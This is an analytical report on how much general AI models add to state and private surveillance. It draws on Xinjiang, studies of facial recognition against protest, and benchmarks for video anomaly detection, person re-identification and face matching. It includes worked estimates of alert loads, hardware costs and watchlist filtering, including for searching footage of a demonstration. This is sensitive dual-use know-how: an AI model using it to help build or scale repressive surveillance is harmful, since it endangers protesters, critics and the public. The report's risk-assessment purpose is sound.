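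All six stages therefore worked, if imperfectly, before general models existed, but they required a great deal of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and monitor residents. If all of them served at the same time, that was about 15,400 for every million Turkic Muslims, close to the Stasi's 17,500 staff and informers per million East Germans. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard that their eyes were "tired and reddened". The app also monitored the officials themselves by scoring their performance. Human Rights Watch did not know how long the authorities could sustain this effort, but thought they might automate some of the collection.

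In *The Sentinel State*, which he discusses in an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's political control depends less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on the people who run its surveillance state. His argument gives reasons both against and for a threshold. It suggests that technology has mattered less than its critics fear, but also that a technology able to do those people's work would matter a great deal.

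### Five actors and where each gets stuck

A state with a mature system, such as China's, already has cameras, ID numbers and linked databases. Its bottleneck is the decision stage, where officials have to work out which of many alerts matter. A model that could read an official's notes, compare them with the household's records and close the case might help it a lot, whereas another face-recognition program would add little.

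A state without such a system has trouble much earlier, at collection. It may have few cameras and no reliable population register. Next, it would have to link its databases, which took even China years. China's Ministry of Public Security proposed a national digital surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, in 1998. By the end of 2005, according to Xu, only about 40 of some 320 prefectures (the level of government below the province) had completed the first phase. Newcomers can now buy much of this equipment. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies, and cite a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos as an example. A general model might replace some of the engineers who connect cameras to databases, though it can't install the cameras.

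An agency in a democracy can avoid much of the collection problem by buying data that companies have already gathered, but it still has to link and interpret the data. Ball, who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks for the *Guardian*, recalls that the US National Security Agency wanted to "collect it all" but could not analyse so much data in real time. After the agency had spent billions of dollars, the one success it could show for the programme was catching an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. This suggests that poor analysis limited the programme, but terrorist plots are rare, and the agency might have found few even with perfect analysis. An agency in a democracy also faces limits at the action stage that Xinjiang's police do not, because it may need a warrant and will eventually have to persuade a court.

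A company watching its staff controls the cameras, email and door passes and knows who everyone is, so it is limited mainly by detection. If 5,000 employees each send 40 messages a day, and a reader needs ten seconds for each, the company would need about 70 people reading full time. A shop watching its customers is more likely to be limited by identification, since most customers don't show who they are when they enter. The company can dismiss staff and the shop can exclude customers, but neither can make an arrest.

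A private group, such as an extremist network that wants to find its critics, has no cameras or official records. Its main limit is collecting data, because it can get only what people post, what data brokers will sell and what it can steal. That may be enough to hunt one journalist. Monitoring a whole city would be harder, but a group that copied every public account in the city and tried to identify the owners would be doing mass surveillance on a small budget. It could act on the results through harassment or violence, without a court or police force.

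### Effects on protest

The best evidence that automated analysis strengthens political control comes from Beraja and colleagues, who studied facial recognition in China. They matched 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, covering protests, demands and threats, with government purchasing records. In the quarter after unrest rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

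This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works. Places buy it because they have had unrest, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. They first used data from weather stations, together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, to predict how much unrest a prefecture would have. They then tested whether the prediction held less well in places where the police already owned more facial recognition. In simplified form, their model was:

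unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + controls

Here "AI" is the police's stock of facial-recognition contracts as of the previous quarter, and "weather" is the predicted unrest. With all three variables in standard deviations, b was about 0.92 and c about −0.23. So in a prefecture with an average stock of contracts, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest went with about 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. In a prefecture whose stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter smaller.

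The camera results are even more relevant to the example city. High-resolution cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. Where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock reduced the weather's effect on unrest by more than half. This is what one would expect if police had enough footage but too little capacity to analyze it. Police departments that had bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols.

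Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition were not random, so prefectures with more of it might have differed in some other way that reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues checked two likely explanations. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no comparable effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology. Past unrest did not explain the result either. The estimate, c, is still imprecise. It is significant at the 5% level with the full set of controls, but only at the 10% level in some other versions. They also caution that they are not attributing China's political stability mainly to AI. Their results show that automating a stage can matter, but because they studied specialised facial recognition, the results don't show how much a general model would add to a police force that already has it.

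### Effects on arrests and public spending

A government that can identify its opponents may also spend less on everyone else. Xu observes that dictators don't know what individual citizens really think, because people hide their opposition. A dictator who can't identify the likely organisers of a protest pays for welfare and public services to keep the many moderate critics from joining them. Better surveillance makes the organisers easier to find and detain, so Xu predicts more arrests and lower spending.

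Xu tested this on nearly 3,000 Chinese counties, using differences in when the Golden Shield Project reached them. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in counties that got the system with the change over the same period in counties that had not. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, ID tracking and internet monitoring. Counties in prefectures that had completed it by 2005 later spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others. An alternative model, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gave 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

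The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. For this phase, Xu counted political prisoners using a database that a US congressional commission compiles from the records of human rights organisations. The pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners per county per year than the others, against an average of 0.13 for all counties, which Xu describes as almost a doubling. The absolute increase is small, roughly 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

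Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties with the first-phase system, and the shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security. This is some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the counties just moved money from welfare and agriculture to security.

By 2017, police in the pilot counties were no longer making more political arrests than police in other counties. They may have already imprisoned most of the dissidents they wanted, or people may have learned to hide. Xu's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The prisoner records are also incomplete, and security budgets pay for ordinary policing as well as repression.

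Xu's findings on cameras may be compatible with those of Beraja and colleagues, although they appear to conflict. The police might use cameras to identify and arrest more people after a protest without preventing the next one, and the pilot systems were part of a project that had already built databases of the population. More troublingly, the numbers of arrests and protests can also move in opposite directions because a system that deters people thoroughly leaves nobody to arrest.

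### Effects on speech

Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or activity because someone might be watching. This is the hardest of the harms of surveillance to measure because conversations that didn't happen leave no record, unlike arrests and protests. Someone who has stopped criticising the government also looks much like someone who never wanted to.

Many former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. One said that people did not know which apps or websites were unlawful. That uncertainty probably deterred people from more than a clear ban would have, because the only safe course was to avoid anything that might be banned. After another alarm at a checkpoint, Alim spent weeks at home and stopped going to internet cafés with a friend.

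These accounts come from people who had left the region, and they can't show how common such behaviour was or separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the camps. The same camera is likely to change behaviour far more where people are threatened with indefinite detention than in a city where the worst outcome is a fine.

The effect may also weaken with time. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring in China makes people more compliant in everyday matters because they regulate their own behaviour and watch one another. They expect this to fade as people get used to being watched and revise their estimates of the risk. A study done soon after new cameras went up could therefore overstate the lasting effect on everyday compliance. It could also miss the damage to political speech if the few people who would have organised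 a protest had permanently stopped speaking out.

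## Judging uplift in video: finding unusual events

The example city's 200 analysts can watch 0.37% of what its 10,000 cameras record, so an obvious use of a general model is to scan the rest and flag anything an analyst should check. Computer scientists call this video anomaly detection and were working on it well before general models existed. Their older detectors are part of the baseline a new model has to beat.

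### Detectors trained on labelled footage

The field's best-known test is UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 surveillance videos that Sultani, Chen and Shah introduced in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018). Half show one of 13 kinds of event, such as robbery, fighting, arson or a road accident, and half show nothing unusual. Ten annotators found the videos by searching YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages.

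Marking the exact seconds of every crime would have taken too long, so the training labels recorded only whether a video contained a crime somewhere. The detector had to work out where. It cut each video into 32 segments and gave every segment a score between 0 and 1. Training then compared the highest-scoring segment of a crime video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one, using a penalty that in simplified form was:

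penalty = max(0, 1 − top score in crime video + top score in normal video)

The penalty shrinks as the gap between the two top scores grows. After thousands of rounds, the detector gave high scores to the moments in crime videos that were unlike anything in normal videos.

Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen frame from an unusual event scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary frame. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. The 2018 detector reached 75.4%, ten points better than the best older method in the comparison. When set to raise an alarm at a score of 0.5, it had a false alarm rate of 1.9% on normal videos. It missed a burglar climbing through an office window at night, and raised an alarm when people gathered in a street to watch a relay race.

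Later detectors of this type reached almost 88%, but they still needed suitable training footage. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) questions whether anyone could have videos of every possible anomaly at training time, since such events are rare.

Detectors can also fail when moved to a new camera. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built simple detectors that learned what normal footage looked like in one place and flagged whatever looked different. They averaged an AUC of 70% when tested on the same dataset, but 50% on other datasets, which is no better than chance. When set to catch 90% of unusual frames, they produced a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour from a single camera recording ten frames a second. Such a camera produces only 36,000 frames an hour, so the detectors were flagging nearly everything. Rashidi deliberately used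 a simple method, and a detector trained on crimes as well as normal footage should do better. Still, the result shows that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a detector will work in a city with 10,000 different camera views.

### From captions to questions

General models offered a way to skip the training. In 2024 Zanella, Menapace and colleagues published a system called LAVAD in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection*. It works by turning video into text:

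1. A captioning model describes every sixteenth frame in a sentence.
2. The system replaces bad captions with better-fitting ones from elsewhere in the same video.
3. A language model summarises the captions from a ten-second window and rates the scene from 0 (standard) to 1 (suspicious).
4. The system adjusts each score using the scores of similar moments.

LAVAD reached an AUC of 80.3% on UCF-Crime without training on surveillance footage. Dropping the ten-second summaries lowered the AUC to 72.7%, probably because a single frame often doesn't show whether two people are hugging or fighting. Asking the language model to answer as a law enforcement agency added about one percentage point.

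*VERA* (Ye, Liu and He, 2024) removed the separate language model and put questions directly to a vision-language model. Performance depended heavily on the wording. Asking one model "Are there any abnormal events in the video?" gave an AUC of 65%, and another simple question gave 53%. VERA searches for better questions by having one copy of the model answer the current questions about training videos while another copy reviews the mistakes and rewrites the questions. The model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) never change. The final five questions cover things like people, vehicles or objects that are out of place, and they brought the AUC to 86.6%. VERA still needs labelled videos to find its questions, so it falls between a trained detector and a system that lets an operator type whatever they want to know.

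By 2026, systems could reach a score like this without the labelled videos. *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis* (2026) reports 86.3% on UCF-Crime with no training. *SEEK-VAU* (2026) reports 87.7% for a system that had not trained on UCF-Crime and looked at no more than 18 frames per video, choosing which frames to inspect as it went along. A comparable version with a fixed choice of frames scored 70.4%.

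Bigger models may not be much better at finding unusual events in video. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) compares two ways of scoring frames with a yes-or-no question. One uses the model's answer, which gives every "no" frame the same score. The other uses the probability the model gave to "yes". On UCF-Crime, switching to the probability raised a model with 2 billion parameters from 59.0% to 87.5%, and one with 38 billion from 76.6% to 87.5%. Much of the small model's apparent lack of ability was therefore due to the cruder scoring method.

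So on this benchmark, general models have roughly caught up with specialised detectors but haven't clearly passed them. This result may slightly overstate the general models' ability, because the videos have been public for years and could have been in their training data.

These results are weak evidence about the most capable commercial models. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested a closed commercial model in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, but it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Google model. They cut footage into clips of one to three seconds and asked the model whether each contained anomalous behaviour. With one typical instruction, every three-second clip the model flagged contained a real anomaly, but it found only 4.5% of the anomalies. When they added a list of the event types to look for, it found 53% of the anomalies, but only 81% of the clips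 it flagged contained one. On a second dataset, with sharper images, the model found only about a third of the anomalies even with the best instructions.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model could recognize the events but could not pick out the ones that mattered. That is a serious weakness in an alarm meant to catch anything unusual, but it matters less to an operator who already knows what to look for. A frontier model might do much better at both tasks, but someone would have to test it.

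### The VESSI study

The most useful study for the example city is by Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, because it reports both how many of the relevant frames models find and how often they raise false alarms. The researchers, from the University of Padua and the Italian company CY4GATE, extracted one frame per second from all 950 crime videos in UCF-Crime, about 34 hours of footage. They then asked four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, whether each frame showed the crime named in the video's label.

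Each question came in three wordings. For fighting, for example, the easy wording was "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" In the medium wording, the question was whether the frame showed something that could be interpreted as fighting. In the hard wording, it was whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that the frame depicted fighting-like behaviour "or consequences". Only a "yes" counted as an alert.

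To check the answers, the researchers inspected 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by hand and could recognise the crime in 2,342. They also ran the models on 50 normal videos, asking about all 13 crimes each time.

| Model | Recall, hand-checked frames | False positive rate, hand-checked frames | Frames flagged per question, normal videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.35% | 6.44% | 0.07% |
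| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.73% | 17.81% | 1.43% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.32% | 54.97% | 17.11% |
| InstructBLIP | 94.71% | 81.95% | 41.91% |

None of these models is both sensitive and selective. InstructBLIP finds nearly every crime because it outputs "yes" for most inputs. Qwen2.5-VL, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, is the only one with a false alarm rate low enough to consider using it in a large camera network, but it misses three out of four relevant frames.

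Missing a frame is less serious than missing an event, since a two-minute fight gives the model 120 chances to flag it. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 87% of both the fighting and the robbery videos, but in only 23% of the shooting videos and 33% of the abuse videos. Some of those flags will have been on frames that didn't show the event.

Cavasin and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-VL reduced "review time" by more than 85%. They compared the time the computer took to process the videos with the videos' running time. Each crime category had an average of 156 minutes of footage, which the model processed in 23 minutes. Because it processed one frame per second of video and took 0.145 seconds per frame, the saving would be about 85% regardless of the model's answers. By the same measure, InstructBLIP saved 91%, although it flagged 83% of all frames and an analyst would still have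 had to review nearly everything. Nobody in the study timed an analyst, so the 85% can't be used as a measure of uplift.

### A day of alerts in the example city

The false alarm rates allow a better estimate. At one frame per second, the city's cameras produce 864 million frames a day. Suppose the city asks Qwen2.5-VL one question about each frame, such as whether it shows a fight, and an analyst needs 30 seconds to check and dismiss each alert.

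| Share of frames flagged | Alerts per day | Hours of review per day | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | about 605,000 | 5,040 | 1,600 |
| 6.44% | 55.6 million | 463,680 | 1,600 |

The 200 analysts have 1,600 hours a day only if they all work an eight-hour day and do nothing else. Even at the lower rate, they would need more than three times that many hours. At the higher rate, using the model would take longer than watching all 240,000 hours of footage that the city's cameras record each day, so the city would be better off without the model.

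The 6.44% rate is 92 times the 0.07% rate because the two come from different kinds of footage. The 6.44% is for frames from crime videos in which the crime itself isn't recognisable. Many of these will show the moments before a robbery or the street after a fight, and the model is asked about the crime that happens just before or after. The hard wording also mentions consequences, which encourages a "yes" to the aftermath. The 0.07% is for videos in which no crime occurs. The questions there cover 13 crimes, most of which look nothing like what is on screen, so it is usually easy to answer "no" correctly.

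Most of a city's footage is uneventful, so the lower rate is probably closer to what the city would see. But a few difficult cameras could change the total. If 1% of the footage resembled the crime videos (the pavement outside a nightclub, say), the overall rate would be 0.13% and the alerts would nearly double. The 0.07% is also uncertain, because it is based on 50 videos and the model raised any flag in only about 30 of the 1,950 combinations of video, crime and wording.

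That last figure also means that false alarms come in clusters, which helps the city. When the model flagged something in a normal video, it flagged 4% to 5% of the frames on average. Software could merge neighbouring flags into one alert, or ignore a flag unless the next few frames are also flagged. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a conventional system in which such checks were the main reason that false fire alarms fell from 52% to 4%. If merging turned every five flags into one alert, the city's 605,000 alerts would become about 121,000. Reviewing them would take 1,008 hours, which the analysts could just about manage if they asked only one question.

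However, nearly all of that work would be wasted. Suppose the cameras capture 72 fights a day, each lasting two minutes. Those fights would appear in 8,640 of the 864 million frames. With a recall of 25%, the model would flag about 2,190 of those 8,640 frames, alongside roughly 605,000 false alarms, so about one alert in 277 would be real. Analysts who dismiss hundreds of false alerts in a row may well start dismissing the real ones too.

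Qwen2.5-VL improves only modestly on the older baseline's false alarm rate. The 2018 detector had a false alarm rate of 1.9% on normal videos while looking for all 13 kinds of event at once. Qwen2.5-VL would flag up to 0.91% of frames if asked all 13 questions. The comparison is rough, since the test videos differed and Sultani and colleagues did not report recall at the same setting, but it suggests that false alarms fell by perhaps a factor of two, and the city needs a much larger reduction.

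### Computing cost and a second model

Cavasin and colleagues ran their models on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming. Qwen2.5-VL took about 0.145 seconds per frame and drew about 215 watts. The city's cameras produce 10,000 frames per second, so it would need 1,450 of these cards, which would draw about 312 kilowatts in total. At $2,000 per card and $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the cards would cost $2.9 million and the electricity about $1,100 a day. The computers to house the cards would cost extra, but a city of a million people could afford the system far more easily than the 54,750 analysts it would otherwise need.

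Each further question adds another 1,450 cards, unless the operator can combine several questions in one prompt without losing accuracy. More elaborate methods need much more hardware. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that LAVAD needs 2.03 seconds per frame. At that speed, the city would need about 20,300 processors.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use large models less. *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025) argues that running them on every frame is unnecessary. In *Cerberus* (2025), a lightweight filter picks out suspicious frames and a vision-language model describes only those. *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026) puts the filter next to the camera, so most video never has to be sent anywhere. In *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think*, Gao, Yang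 and colleagues (2026) trained a model to skim a whole video, isolate the suspicious part, examine it more closely and correct its first guess if necessary. They report that it is fast enough for real-time use. If a filter passed on one frame in twenty, the city would need 73 cards for the larger model instead of 1,450, but it would miss every event the filter didn't flag.

The same idea can reduce false alarms. The city could run Qwen2.5-VL on all the footage and have a stronger model re-examine each alert before an analyst sees it. Suppose the stronger model rejects 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. These figures are illustrative guesses, and the stronger model might misjudge the same misleading scenes.

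At the 0.07% rate, checking would cut the 605,000 alerts to about 30,000, which would take 252 hours to review. The analysts could handle six such questions a day. Even at LAVAD's slow speed, 14 processors could check the alerts. If the city paid a commercial provider one cent per alert, it would spend about $6,000 a day. At the 6.44% rate, checking would cost $556,000 a day and still leave 23,000 hours of review. At either rate, overall recall would fall from 25% to about 23%, because the stronger model would wrongly reject a tenth of the real alerts. It could not offset this loss by finding frames the weaker model had missed, because it would check only the weaker model's alerts.

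This division of labour limits what a threshold could do. The small models that would do most of the monitoring are open-weight and run on gaming hardware, so no developer can withdraw them. A frontier developer would control only the final check. That check could still remove enough false alarms to make the system usable for analysts, but nobody has yet measured how many a frontier model would remove.

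### Searching without training a detector

Older detectors already have some of a general model's ability to find events it has not been trained to find. *Learning Where and When* (2026) reports tests in which researchers left one type of event, such as shootings or explosions, out of the detectors' training footage. Two older designs lost only about 4% to 9% of their detection performance. Training on other events, such as robberies and fights, had evidently taught them something about unusual events in general.

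The operator can't tell such a detector what to look for, though. It only reports that something is unusual, and whoever chose the training videos determined what counts as unusual. Changing its target means collecting and labelling new footage. UCF-Crime took ten annotators and several months. Gao and colleagues needed 20 annotators and about 650 hours for the main part of a newer collection. With a general model, the operator can change the target by typing a sentence. *AnyAnomaly* (2025) describes a system built to let users define what counts as an anomaly without any model training.

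For surveillance, the main uplift is the ability to search for new kinds of events quickly. A government that wanted to find people handing out leaflets would previously have needed a large set of leafleting videos, or analysts to watch the footage. It can now ask a model to find them, and search for something different later the same day. How well the models would do this is uncertain, because the benchmarks contain crimes, accidents and odd behaviour, and leafleting is visually much subtler than a crime such as arson.

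False alarms also matter far less in a search than in continuous monitoring, because the operator can narrow down the footage first. Suppose the city wants to know what happened around a demonstration that 50 cameras recorded for three hours. The footage would contain 540,000 frames, which one graphics card could process in 22 hours and ten cards in a little over two. At the 0.07% rate, the analysts would have 378 alerts to check, about three hours' work for one person. Even at 6.44%, they would have about 35,000 alerts, which would take 290 hours to review, and 200 analysts could finish that in an afternoon. They would miss many relevant frames, but they would need only one good frame of each person to start identifying that person.

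## Judging uplift across cameras: following one person

Once the analysts have a clear frame of someone at the demonstration, they can try to find out where that person came from and where they went next. To do so, they have to recognise the same person on other cameras, which may show them from behind, in poor light or with their face covered. Specialised software does this in four steps:

1. A detector finds each person in a frame and cuts out a small image of them.
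2. A second model, called an encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers. Its training brings the lists for one person closer together and pushes the lists for different people apart.
3. The system measures how far the wanted person's list is from every stored list and ranks the stored images from nearest to furthest.
4. It joins the likely matches into a route, using times and camera positions to rule out journeys nobody could have made.

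The encoder only has to process each sighting once. After that, a search is simple arithmetic on stored numbers, so it can cover millions of images quickly.

The encoder can use different features. Face recognition can name someone if the operator has identity photos, and it still works after the person changes clothes. Re-identification uses clothing, build and belongings, so it works from behind. It doesn't provide a name, and it usually works only until the person changes clothes. Gait recognition compares how a person's outline moves over successive frames. Number-plate tracking is much easier because every plate is unique and designed to be read, but it follows the car rather than the driver.

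### How researchers score a search

Suppose an analyst searches for two people, each of whom appears in two stored images. The first search ranks its correct images first and fourth, and the second search ranks its correct images second and third. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is correct, so here it is 50%.

Mean average precision (mAP) is higher when a system also ranks the other correct images highly. At each correct image in a search, we calculate the share of results so far that are correct, and the average of these shares is the search's score. The first search scores (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75 and the second scores (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.58. The mAP is the average of the two scores, about 67%.

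Both scores come from tests in which the wanted person is always somewhere in the stored images. In a real city, the cameras may not have recorded that person at all, and the system will still rank someone else first.

Researchers often use IDF1 to score whole routes. *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) defines it as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, after pairing each predicted identity with at most one real person. If a woman passes ten cameras and the system's route for her contains six of those sightings plus two of someone else, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and IDF1 is 67%. A newer score, HOTA, combines how well a system detects people with how well it links their sightings.

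### What specialised systems can do

The best re-identification results compared in *Thinking Before Matching* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) are rank-1 accuracies of 96.8% on the Market-1501 dataset and 88.2% on MSMT17, which is harder. Market-1501 covers 1,501 people and six cameras, far fewer of each than the example city.

Accuracy can fall sharply when people change their clothes, though the size of the fall depends heavily on the data. On two datasets that test this, the best results in the same comparison were 48.1% (PRCC) and 90.2% (VC-Clothes).

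Models also do worse on images from cameras they weren't trained on. Li and Gong (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, tested two versions of an encoder on MSMT17. Rank-1 accuracy was 87.7% for the version trained on other images from MSMT17 and 53.4% for the version trained on Market-1501. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, found a worse case in a small specialised model, whose mAP was 83.6% on Market-1501 and 3.4% on MSMT17.

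Gait recognition is less accurate than re-identification under good conditions. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 76.7% rank-1 accuracy on Gait3D, a dataset of 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras (*DPAGait*, 2026). Changing clothes affects gait recognition too, because a long coat alters a person's outline. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) presents 64.8% on a clothing test as remarkable.

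*Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on tracking across many cameras at once from the AI City Challenge, a research competition. The best HOTA score was 81.2 in 2024, when entrants only had to locate people, and 69.9 in 2025, when they also had to track robots and forklifts and estimate every object's dimensions. The 2024 winner could look ahead in the footage, which works for reconstructing a past route but is impossible when following someone live. The best live system that year scored 67.7. Both contests used synthetic footage of indoor spaces, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating a high score as a sign that a system is ready for deployment.

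Linking sightings is harder than finding people. *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025) reports a score of 83 for detection and 58 for linking. Computing power is less of an obstacle. The system in *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (2026) handles 16 warehouse cameras at about 30 frames a second on one graphics card. At 16 cameras per card, the city's 10,000 cameras would need 625 cards, although they would overlap much less than those in a warehouse.

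Face recognition is the most mature of these technologies, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests it regularly. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) cites two of NIST's results. With visa photos, the best system missed 0.07% of true matches when set to wrongly match 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. With photos from border kiosks, where people don't pose carefully, the best system missed 3.4% at a stricter setting of 1 in 100,000. Street cameras usually get a worse view than a kiosk.

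These systems are still improving, so the baseline that a general model has to beat is rising. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in NIST's latest searches of a gallery of 12 million people, and that its errors on a visa and border test fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry.

### General models on the same tasks

General models are clearly worse than specialised ones at matching faces. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) showed open models pairs of photos and asked whether both were of the same person. The best general model averaged 81.1%, where guessing would score 50%, and a specialised model averaged 97.3% on the same pairs. Larger models weren't reliably better. The researchers couldn't test commercial models because of dataset licences.

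The gap is much wider at the low false match rates a city would need. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, Sony and colleagues found that AdaFace, a specialised model, recognised 98.3% of true matches in a large set of web photos, while BLIP2, the best general model in that test, recognised 37.6%.

Combining the two kinds of model can help. On a harder dataset, at a false match rate of one in a million, AdaFace found 72.6% of true matches alone and 83.3% with the general model BLIP2, a gain of almost 11 percentage points. ArcFace, another specialised model, found 81.3% alone and 82.6% with BLIP2, a gain of little more than one point. The gain over ArcFace is the fairer estimate of uplift because ArcFace was the better specialised model on this test.

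Sony and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 pairs of faces, including 100 that AdaFace had judged wrongly. When they asked only whether the faces were of the same person, GPT-4o was right about all 200 pairs. When they gave it AdaFace's verdict and asked it to explain why, it was right about only 116, so an operator who wants an independent check would need to withhold AdaFace's verdict.

That perfect score may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, because the photos are public and may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Also, only 100 of the pairs showed different people. Making no mistakes on those pairs is consistent with a false match rate as high as 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate of 1 in 100,000.

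General models look better at re-identification mainly because specialised models do much of the searching for them. Zhang and colleagues report a rank-1 accuracy of 94.6% on Market-1501 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a specialised model had already narrowed each search to five images, and Gemini only judged which of those were matches. On CUHK03, a harder dataset, Gemini scored 77.6%, while a smaller general model that the researchers had retrained for the task scored 87.7%. In one example, Gemini treated a bicycle as evidence of who someone was.

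Li and Gong measured the contribution more directly by comparing results with and without a general model. A specialised system with a conventional re-ranking step had a rank-1 accuracy of 58.5% on unfamiliar cameras. When an off-the-shelf general model reassessed the system's top 40 candidates, accuracy was 58.4%, and with a smaller model it fell to 53.2%. Both models helped only after extra training on re-identification images, which raised accuracy to almost 63%.

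*MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested general models without a specialised model to narrow the search, but each question offered only four images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right one 92.3% of the time with ordinary photos, 78.6% when people had changed clothes and 59.7% when the query was a thermal image. Even the 92.3% result is weak evidence that the model could find someone among millions of images from a city's cameras. If each wrong image independently had the same chance of beating the right one, accuracy would fall to about 7% with 100 wrong images. Real searches vary in difficulty, so this estimate is probably too low.

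All the commercial models in these tests are more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### A day of false matches in the example city

Suppose each of the city's million residents passes a camera 50 times a day, which makes 50 million sightings. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search for one wanted person would return 500 false candidates:

50,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 500

An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each could check them in about four hours. On the harder dataset, AdaFace found 87.5% of true matches at this rate, so it might find 44 of the wanted person's 50 sightings. About one candidate in twelve would then be correct. If the person had left town, all 500 candidates would be wrong.

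If the city has a watchlist of 1,000 people, the system has to compare every sighting with all 1,000, so the number of false candidates rises to 500,000 a day. Each passer-by who isn't on the list has about a 1% chance of setting off an alarm at each camera. NIST (2021) accounts for the size of the list by defining its false positive identification rate as dependent on the number of people enrolled.

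The city could use a stricter setting, which would miss more true matches, or it could use travel times. If the system has a record of where a person was ten minutes ago, it only needs to search the cameras they could have reached since then. The last row of the table assumes that these cameras account for 1% of the city's sightings.

| Search | False candidates for one person | False candidates for 1,000 people | Hours to check the 1,000-person list |
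|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 4,167 |
| Whole city, 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 417 |
| Reachable cameras, 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 42 |

The 200 analysts have at most 1,600 hours a day, so either change would make the watchlist manageable. But travel times only help if the analysts start with a confirmed sighting of each person. Travel times help less after someone spends three hours indoors, because by then the person could be almost anywhere in the city. A wrong link also leads the system to search the area around a stranger.

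False matches are also unevenly spread, because someone who resembles the wanted person may trigger matches at dozens of cameras. An analyst can quickly dismiss these matches as a group, but travel times between cameras may not rule them out, since the lookalike actually made the journey.

*ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obtain travel limits from data. The researchers recorded how long people took to move between 16 cameras and ruled out any candidate who appeared at the second camera before leaving the first, or who took longer than anyone had in the data. The second rule could wrongly exclude someone who stopped for coffee. Kim and colleagues note that such filters are long established in re-identification, so they belong in the baseline.

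### Searching by description

Sometimes the police have no picture of the person, only a witness who remembers a red coat and a grey rucksack. Language models may add the most in these cases, because the search starts from a description in words.

Specialised systems can already search images for a person who matches a written description. *ROGLE* (2026) reports rank-1 accuracies of 76.9%, 67.0% and 65.2% on three standard datasets. *Dual-Granularity Cross-Modal Identity Association for Weakly-Supervised Text-to-Person Image Matching* (2025) reports that the first, CUHK-PEDES, has a test set of 1,000 people in 3,074 images, with descriptions averaging at least 23 words. Real witnesses often remember far less, and the city has far more people to search. If one resident in 10,000 is wearing a red coat and carrying a grey rucksack, even a perfect search for that description will return 100 people.

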